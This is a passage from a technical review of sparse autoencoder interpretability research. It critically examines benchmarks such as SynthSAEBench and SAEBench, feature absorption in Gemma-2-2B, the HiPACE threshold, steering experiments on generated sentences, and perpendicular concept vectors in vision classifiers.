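*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines hierarchy, correlation and superposition in a much larger model. Its 16,384 concepts have nearly random directions in 768 dimensions. A few concepts are common and most are rare, with frequencies from 40% to 0.05%. An input contains 34 concepts on average.

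About two thirds of the concepts belong to 128 trees. Each tree has a root with four children, and the branching continues for two more levels. A child can occur only with its parent, and its strength rises and falls with the parent's. At most one child of a parent can occur at a time. To add correlation, the generator draws correlated Gaussian variables and marks a concept as present when its variable exceeds a threshold. It then removes children whose parents are absent.

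The benchmark compares SAEs with 4,096 units, because real SAEs presumably have fewer units than the network has concepts. The main scores are:

- An MCC based on directions. It matches each unit to a different concept and averages the absolute cosines between their directions. The MCC in earlier sections used correlations between values instead.
- F1, which measures whether a unit is active when its best-matching concept is present. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the unit's activity that is correct) and recall (the share of the concept's occurrences that the unit detects).

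The two scores are sensitive to different failures. The next table applies them to examples from the section on sparse objectives. In the first two rows, each concept occurs in 10% of inputs. In the hierarchy, the child occurs in 80% of the inputs that contain the parent.

| Unit and the concept it is scored against | Absolute cosine | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged unit for a and b, which occur together in 8% of inputs; scored against a | 0.71 | 0.91 |
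| The same unit when a and b are independent | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Absorption: parent's unit; parent | 1 | 0.33 |
| Absorption: child's unit; child | 0.71 | 1 |
| Mixed direction a + 0.24b, active exactly when a is present; a | 0.97 | 1 |

Correlation therefore inflates F1 in the same way as it inflates an MCC based on values. It does not inflate the cosine, but the cosine barely changes when a single component is mixed.

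A comparison of five types of SAE at sparsity levels from 15 to 45 gave a clear ranking. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active units one at a time based on the part of the activation still unexplained, reconstructed best but had poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK SAEs and the closely related JumpReLU SAEs came in between.

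The SAEs' best F1 was about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent concepts reached 0.974, so a linear readout can detect these concepts more accurately than the SAE units do. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision, and no setting brought both close to 1.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased superposition by packing the same concepts into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance while their MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that a more flexible encoder can exploit chance overlaps between directions without finding the concepts.

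The Matryoshka SAEs' lead suggests that resisting absorption helped more than any additional hedging hurt. But the benchmark is a mild test of hedging, because a parent's four children never occur together, so on average each child accompanies at most a quarter of its parent's occurrences. A parent with one dominant child would mix with it much more, as the two-unit example shows.

### What changes with correlation and hierarchy

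Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlation setting from 0 to 0.25 and left the hierarchy in place. As the setting increased, F1 fell slightly and MCC showed no clear pattern. The share of variance explained rose for every type except Matryoshka SAEs, which had a problem with inactive units. One would expect better reconstruction and worse detection if the SAEs were mixing correlated concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that superposition and hierarchy overshadow the effect of correlation.

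The correlations may also be too weak to matter. The generator produces them from a matrix F, which has one row per concept and 25 columns and is filled with random Gaussian numbers of standard deviation s. The correlation between two concepts' Gaussian variables is the dot product of their rows. These correlations vary around zero with a standard deviation of s²√25, or 0.05 at the standard setting of s = 0.1. Converting the variables into presence or absence weakens the correlations further. For two concepts that each occur in 1% of inputs, a correlation of 0.05 between the variables becomes a correlation of about 0.004 between the concepts.

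The variables stay weakly correlated even when s is raised. The squared entries in each row of F can sum to at most 0.99, and the generator shrinks the whole matrix if any row exceeds that limit. With 16,384 rows, this happens once s passes about 0.125. Above that point the typical correlation between the variables stays near 0.08, so values of s in the upper half of the range produce nearly the same data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about concepts that correlate at 0.5 or 0.8.

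Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a deeper hierarchy, in which each parent had two children and the trees had six levels below the root, so that nearly every concept belonged to a tree. The ranking of SAE types stayed the same. They did not test a version without hierarchy, so we can't tell how much of the gap to perfect recovery comes from hierarchy and how much from superposition or from having four times as many concepts as units.

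### Whether common benchmarks track the truth

For language models, nobody knows the true concepts, so researchers compare SAEs using indirect tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked three tests from the standard suite, SAEBench, against the known concepts of SynthSAEBench:

- Sparse probing predicts a concept from a few units.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the units most important for one concept and checks that related concepts, such as other professions, remain easy to predict.
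- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts from a classifier trained on data where two concepts always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. It removes the units for the unwanted concept and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears.

He adapted each test to synthetic concepts and ran it on 35 trained SAEs and several controls. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's results and the true scores, where 1 means the test ranked the SAEs perfectly. All the concepts tested are among the 4,096 most frequent, and the SAEs have enough units to represent that many.

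| Test | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 16 units, single concepts | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing with 16 units, combinations of concepts | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, removing 10 units | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, removing 500 units | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, removing 10 units | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, removing 500 units | −0.64 | −0.42 |

TPP and SCR deal most directly with related or correlated concepts, but they are the least reliable tests. At SCR's standard setting of 10 units, a perfect SAE, built from the true directions and activations, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On variants of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b, scores on both tests fell during training when the tests removed 500 units.

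Chanin recommends abandoning both tests and considers a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets the most reliable test. But sparse probing doesn't use the directions that units add. When he shuffled these directions among the units of a published SAE for Gemma-2-2b, the accuracy on the 113 datasets stayed at 0.881. Sparse probing would therefore not detect a mixed direction unless the encoder was also wrong. Its scores still correlate with the direction-based MCC across trained SAEs, probably because SAEs with better encoders usually have better directions too.

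Sparse probing accuracy also saturates early. Probes for single concepts using 16 units were more than 99% accurate on nearly every trained SAE, although the SAEs' true MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another test, RAVEL, edits one attribute of an entity and checks that the others stay the same. Its score does fall when directions are shuffled, from 0.70 to 0.29, but it needs a real language model and cannot be checked against synthetic concepts.

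### Chance matches

As described earlier, Joshi and colleagues found high MCCs for random units when the MCC compares values. They estimate that the MCC of m random units on n examples is at least about √(2 log m / n), up to a constant. For 4,096 units, this gives 0.13 with 1,000 examples and 0.29 with 200. They also advise against using the MCC with fewer than ten examples per unit. That rule seems too strict for wide dictionaries, because the MCC in their formula depends much more on the number of examples than on the number of units.

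The formula assumes values that vary smoothly, though, and Joshi and colleagues exclude discrete concepts from their analysis. Rare concepts are more vulnerable to chance matches. Suppose a concept occurs in one of 1,000 examples, and each of 4,096 units is active on one example chosen at random. About four units will be active only on the example containing the concept, and so will correlate with it perfectly. The direction-based MCC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the test sample. In 768 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random directions has an absolute cosine of only about 0.15, so the MCCs of 0.56 to 0.79 in Chanin's experiments reflect partial recovery rather than chance.

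Using directions requires knowing the true ones, which is possible only with synthetic data. It also assumes that each concept corresponds to one direction. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a concept represented by its sine and cosine, which are both needed to determine it. The value-based MCC fell from about 0.85 when they spread each concept over two units to 0.65 with ten, although no information was lost.

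### What the synthetic activations assume

All these SAE experiments assume that activations are sums of concept directions. A common defence of SAEs is that they fail on language models because real activations are not such sums. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso respond that SAEs also fail on the benchmark, where the assumption holds, and conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training. The experiment shows that SAEs can fail even when the assumption holds, but not that it holds in language models, where flawed SAEs and a false assumption may both contribute to the failures.

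The benchmark's directions are also unrelated to meaning. The direction for "cow" is no closer to the one for "animal" than to any other, and concepts that often occur together have directions no more similar than those that never do. If a real network places related concepts close together, their overlap and dependence will reinforce each other, making the concepts harder for an SAE to separate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not model such geometry, and that nobody knows how many concepts a language model has or how strongly they correlate.

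Measuring the correlations with an SAE would be circular, because absorption can hide a hierarchy, and merging two features into one unit leaves no pair of units to compare. Human labels or supervised probes would give better estimates, but only for concepts that someone has thought to label. Tests by other researchers would also help, since Chanin is an author of both toy-model papers, as well as the benchmark and the audit that uses it.

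## Tests on trained language and vision models

An entangled unit, one that responds to or changes several concepts, is harder to explain in a trained network than in synthetic data because nobody knows the network's true concept directions. The extraction method may have mixed concepts that the network keeps apart. The texts or images given to the extractor may have included too few examples of one concept without the other. Or the network itself may have learned the concepts as one.

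These explanations predict different results. If the method is at fault, a supervised probe should separate the concepts using the same activations. If the extractor's data are at fault, the same method should do better after retraining on data where the concepts are uncorrelated. If the network has merged the concepts, even a probe trained on equal numbers of every combination should fail on those that are normally rare. This last test is not conclusive, because a linear probe may miss concepts that the network stores nonlinearly and may find information that the network never uses.

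### Absorption of first letters

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a concept with exact labels, the first letter of a token (a word or word fragment that a language model processes as one piece). The token "short" always starts with S, so "short" and "starts with S" form a strict hierarchy. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with examples of words and their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. For each of the 26 letters, they trained a linear probe on the activations at that word and tested it on held-out tokens.

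One of the published SAEs for layer 3, with about 16,000 units and an L0 of 59, has a unit that looks like a detector for S, with an F1 of 0.81. This unit is inactive on the token "short", although the probe classifies it correctly and the model can spell it. Instead, a unit that responds to variants of the word "short" is active. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S unit's, but its value on this token is about five times as high, so it adds about as much of the S direction as the S unit would.

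Setting the "short" unit to zero weakened the model's preference for S far more than zeroing any other unit. Removing the probe's direction from this unit eliminated the effect. The unit thus carries the letter information that the model uses to spell the word, as the theory of absorption predicts.

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter:

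1. Find the units that represent the letter. Start with the best one and add another whenever it raises the F1 of a small probe by more than 0.03. This allows for splitting, as in one SAE with separate units for uppercase and lowercase L.
2. Collect the tokens that the full probe classifies correctly but on which all these units are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample.
3. For each token, estimate how much every other unit contributes to the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average score of the other letters.
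4. Count an absorption if the largest contribution exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0 and the direction of that unit has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens that the full probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues consider this an underestimate, because it misses cases where several units share the absorbed direction or where the main unit is only weakly active. But it could also be too high. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction exceeds a cosine of 0.025 with the probe about 11% of the time. A unit for a single token might also have a large effect only because spelling a token requires information about which token it is. The test that removed the probe's direction rules this out for "short", but the general procedure does not include that test.

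The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and their own SAEs for two other language models. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, with no clear pattern across layers. Both effects fit the theory, since a wider SAE has more units for individual tokens and a sparser one gains more from using one unit instead of two. The measure works only up to layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter information to the position where it gives its answer.

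Changing L0 did not make the SAE units perform as well as the probes. Letter units had high precision and low recall at a low L0, and low precision and high recall at a high L0, much as in the synthetic benchmark. The best compromise was an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second.

The network has probably not merged the concepts, since the probes can predict the first letter of tokens held out of their training. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the data, because no text contains "short" without its first letter. A toy version can, because it allows the dependence between concepts to be varied. An SAE with four units recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only together with another, even though its frequency was unchanged.

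### A threshold for families of concepts

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different failure, closer to merging, in which child concepts such as "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a shared direction for "fruit". In their model, each child has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the parent's direction, rᵢ is specific to that child, and v and all the rᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors. When k children are present, the activation is the sum of their directions.

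They compare two ways to represent this sum under a penalty of λ per active unit. Separate units for the children reconstruct it exactly at a cost of λk. A single unit for the parent costs λ, plus a squared error of α²k from the children's own directions. The parent unit is therefore cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1).

The threshold is 0.50 for two children and 0.33 for four when α² = 0.25. There is no threshold for one child, because a parent unit can't save anything. This applies to the first-letter task, where each token is exactly one child, so the result neither explains nor contradicts the absorption that Chanin and colleagues measured. Zhang and colleagues also treat the two as separate.

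The theorem compares only these two strategies, and for two children neither is always the best. If α² = 0.25, one child's unit can represent both children with a squared error of 0.45, less than the parent unit's 0.50, at the same penalty. One child's unit has the lower error for every positive α, so the parent unit does not minimize the total loss at any penalty when two children are present.

In synthetic data, the predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one for all 30 combinations of settings. But this mainly checks the algebra, because the researchers calculated the loss of both strategies for each input and compared them. When they trained SAEs, the results matched the prediction in 12 of 16 cases.

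The test on a real network used published SAEs for Pythia-160M and families of nouns from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test of whether members of families with a higher predicted threshold would share a most active unit less often. The test failed, since passing required a correlation of −0.6 or lower and the result was +0.41. They attributed this to family size, which affects how often members share a unit by chance. They then used 50 families to develop another measure, which compares how well the SAE's directions match the parent with how well they match the children, and applied it unchanged to new families. With family size held constant, the correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, well outside the range for randomly assembled families.

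Fixing the measure before the second test makes a chance result unlikely, but the test provides little evidence about the threshold formula. The formula uses the number of children present in an input, but Zhang and colleagues substituted the size of the family. With family size held constant, the formula depends mostly on α², the amount by which the children differ. The result then shows only that SAEs favour a shared direction when the members of a family have similar activations, which is also expected under many other theories. Adding the parent's or the child's direction to the network's activations raised the score for the parent category by the same median amount, 0.052, so this experiment does not distinguish between the theories either.

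In Zhang and colleagues' results, a typical unit's encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.94, which excludes neither hedging nor absorption. They argue that this value rules out hedging, which they describe as a mismatch between the two directions. But hedging in the original sense, described in the previous section, can give a unit the same mixed direction in its encoder and decoder, with a cosine of 1. A mismatch is more typical of absorption, but even there it can be very small. If the "short" unit detected everything in its own direction except the S component, the cosine would still be 0.99.

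### Sentences with a chosen correlation

*From Isolation to Entanglement* can distinguish between all three explanations because it keeps the language model fixed while varying both the extraction method and the correlation in the data used to train that method. The researchers used a grammar to generate more than 382,000 sentences with four labelled concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and about science. They resampled the sentences to make positive sentiment more common in those about science. They then trained probes and several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tested them on 1,007 sentences without the correlation.

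Three comparisons bear on the explanations:

- Probes for each concept were almost perfectly accurate on their own concept and no better than chance on the others. These two networks have therefore not merged the four concepts.
- Probes reached much higher MCCs than any SAE, using the same network and sentences. This difference comes from the method, although the probes also had the advantage of labels.
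- The MCC of the probes stayed fairly constant up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell. Since the network, the method and the test sentences did not change, this drop comes from the training data.

Among the SAEs, only SpADE was similarly stable up to a correlation of 0.5. Its units respond to the distance between an activation and a learned point. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from differences between pairs of inputs, had the best MCC of the unsupervised methods trained on these sentences, and the team reports that it stayed consistent "until we reach correlations of 1.0". SSAEs also beat published SAEs trained on ordinary text when tested on Pythia, but not on Gemma. Shruti Joshi is the first author of the SSAE paper and also an author of this study, so the test is only partly independent.

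A second experiment correlated the past tense with the passive voice and gave broadly similar results. The main exception was that published SAEs recovered the past tense far better than those the team had trained on the generated sentences.

The basic ReLU SAEs were also far less sparse than the published SAEs, with between 41% and 50% of their units active on the test sentences, compared with less than 0.5%. Results from the basic SAEs are therefore weak evidence about the SAEs that researchers normally use. The team's Top-K SAEs, which keep a fixed number of units active, are a fairer test.

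All the SAEs scored high on disentanglement and informativeness but low on completeness, which suggests that most units follow one concept and each concept is spread over many units. The evidence that most units follow one concept is weaker, because the disentanglement score rises with the number of units per concept even if the encoder is no better. Probes restricted to a few units improved little beyond about ten units, except with ReLU SAEs, where they were still improving at 50.

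The vocabulary may explain part of this splitting. The grammar has separate lists of subjects for different combinations of domain and sentiment, with "the evil sorcerer" for negative fantasy and "the successful team" for positive news. Even if domain and sentiment are uncorrelated across sentences, the word "sorcerer" implies fantasy, just as "short" implies S. An SAE with units for such words can spread "fantasy" across them, and some of these units will also carry sentiment.

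### What a correlation of 1.0 means here

The team notes that no method can separate two fully correlated concepts without further assumptions, so it is surprising that SSAEs would still work near 1.0. The appendix suggests an answer. It states that sentiment remains uniformly distributed in the other domains and that only science sentences receive extra positive examples. If all four domains are equally common, the most extreme version of this looks as follows:

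| | Positive | Neutral or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 25% | 0% |
| Other domains | 25% | 50% |

Every science sentence is positive, but half of the positive sentences are not about science, so "science" is a child of "positive" in a hierarchy. The ordinary correlation between the two labels is 0.58, and a larger share of science sentences could raise it to at most 0.82. The settings of 0.9 and 1.0 therefore cannot be ordinary correlations if the appendix describes the sampling correctly.

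This reading also removes the apparent conflict with theory. The theorem behind SSAEs requires domain and sentiment to change separately, and they still can at the highest setting. A positive science sentence and a positive news sentence differ only in domain, while a positive and a negative news sentence differ only in sentiment. However, the main text does not state that the correlation is one-sided, and elsewhere the appendix says only that the team matched the desired correlation as closely as possible. The results at high settings should not be taken as evidence about concepts that correlate at 0.9 in both directions.

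### Steering one concept moves others

Steering tests whether a user can change one concept without changing the rest. For each concept value, such as "positive" or "news", the team found the unit with the largest estimated effect on a probe at the network's final layer. They set this unit to five times its highest value in the training data and measured how the probes for all the concepts responded.

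Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in unrelated ones. Independence is a concept's response to its own unit divided by its total response to units for unrelated concepts. Both would be very large if units affected only their own concepts. The table gives the averages, with independence first.

| SAE | Correlation setting | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
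| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.31; 0.30 | 0.21; 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30; 0.30 | 0.23; 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.29; 0.27 | 0.21; 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.36; 0.30 | 0.33; 0.32 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.28; 0.33 | 0.22; 0.30 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.42; 0.62 | 0.21; 0.25 |

A selectivity of 0.30 means that the unintended changes add up to more than three times the intended one. Each unit can affect seven to nine unrelated concept values, so a typical unintended change is roughly 40% as large as the intended change. Some units were much more selective, with scores of up to 2.74.

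The scores are already low at a setting of 0.1, so this interference doesn't require strong correlation in the SAE's training data. The scores don't rule out harm from correlation, though, because only science and positive sentiment were correlated, and an average over all concepts can hide an effect on one pair, as it did in the image experiments. In the team's examples of generated text, SAEs trained at the highest setting tended to change several concepts at once.

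The size of the intervention may also contribute to the measured interference. Steering at five times the highest normal value can push activations far outside the range where the probes were accurate, and the probes may then respond to changes that do not correspond to any concept. Steering with a supervised direction at the same strength would show how much of the interference comes from the SAEs, but the reported scores cover only SAE units.

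The team trained SSAEs on the network's final layer, where the steering probes also take their input. If they steered at that layer too, no later layer could have spread the change from one concept to another, so the SSAE's directions must themselves contain components that affect the other probes' outputs.

The team also steered two units at once and found that their effects added almost exactly. Predictions from the separate effects explained between 93% and 100% of the variance in the joint effect. This additivity does not establish their conclusion that the units act on separate subspaces. Steering adds a vector to the activation. If the rest of the network responds roughly linearly, the effects of any two vectors will add, even if both point in the same direction. For SSAEs steered at the final layer, a linear probe guarantees additivity. The finding can still help predict the outcome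 of combined edits, including their side effects.

### Should concept vectors be perpendicular?

In vision models, researchers often represent a labelled concept by a concept activation vector. One version points from the average activation of images without the concept to the average of those with it. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, observed that such vectors are similar for concepts that often occur together, such as beards and neckties in photographs of celebrities. They proposed to fit all the vectors jointly with the loss

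L = L_fit + γ‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where L_fit measures how well the vectors explain the activations, the rows of C are the vectors with length 1, and I is the identity matrix. The second term is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular.

They applied this to two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, using 40 labelled attributes of celebrity faces and the body parts of rendered birds. In the bird images, 70% of the birds with a given beak had one particular tail. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were nearly or completely perpendicular in every experiment, and the vectors still separated images with a concept from images without it almost as well as before. For VGG16 on the faces, values of γ between 0.0001 and 1 slightly improved this separation, while much larger values worsened it. Among individual attributes, separation improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young".

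This separation score is a poor test of whether a vector represents only its own concept. If neckties and beards are also correlated in the test images, a necktie vector that includes part of "beard" may score higher because of that part. A lower score after training could then mean that training correctly removed it.

Perpendicular vectors are correct for some networks but not others. Suppose that a network represents two balanced concepts with perpendicular directions a and b, and that the concepts correlate at 0.80 in the images. The difference between averages then gives a + 0.8b for the first concept and 0.8a + b for the second. These vectors have a cosine of 0.98, even though the network's own directions are perpendicular. Replacing them with the nearest perpendicular pair recovers a and b exactly.

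Now suppose the concepts are uncorrelated in the images but the network's own directions are 60 degrees apart. This time the original vectors are correct. Making them perpendicular turns each by 15 degrees, so adding one unit of the first concept also subtracts 0.27 units of the second. Whitening introduced the same error for concepts with a correlation of 0.50. A high cosine between two vectors does not show which situation produced it, and the penalty treats it as an error in both.

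If activations are sums of concept directions, regressing the activations on all the labels at once recovers each direction, even when the directions are not perpendicular, as long as no label is an exact linear combination of the others. Correlation between the labels makes the estimates noisier but does not bias them. Erogullari and colleagues compare their method with a baseline that fits each vector separately, so their comparison shows the benefit of considering the concepts together but not that perpendicular vectors are the best way to do so.

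Their steering results favour the new vectors over this baseline. The evidence from an image generator consists of example images. Adding the original vector for "necktie" also added moustaches and eyeglasses to some faces, whereas the perpendicular vector mostly added the necktie alone.

In a second experiment, Erogullari and colleagues measured the side effects of removing a concept. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and on 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier for blond hair would learn to rely on it. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and to 10% of those without one. Removing the original timestamp vector from the activations made the classifier only slightly more accurate when every test image had a timestamp, and much less accurate on clean images. When they removed the perpendicular vector instead, the classifier did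 well on both.

The original vector probably failed because it contained part of "blond hair", which was far more common among the images with timestamps. Removing the vector would then also remove evidence the classifier needs. The better result suggests that the network represented the timestamp and hair colour in fairly different directions, but it doesn't show that all 40 attributes have perpendicular directions.

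### Correlation learned by the network

Both experiments on artificial correlations in images used the same correlated data to train the classifier and to compute the concept vectors. If the vectors for beak and tail overlap, the network may have learned the two parts as one concept, or the average for each beak may include the tail that usually appears with it. Comparing vectors with and without the penalty cannot distinguish these explanations.

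*From Isolation to Entanglement* avoids this problem by changing only the extractor's data. But it uses two already trained language models, whose training texts the researchers did not control, and four concepts that are easy to recognise from single words. It shows that these models kept the four concepts separate, but not how strongly concepts must correlate during a model's training before the model merges them.

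The bird images would allow a direct test, because researchers can render any combination of parts. They could train one classifier on images with the 70% correlation and another on images that combine beaks and tails at random, then compute each classifier's vectors from the same balanced set of images. If the vectors overlapped more in the first classifier, the difference would have to come from what the network had learned.
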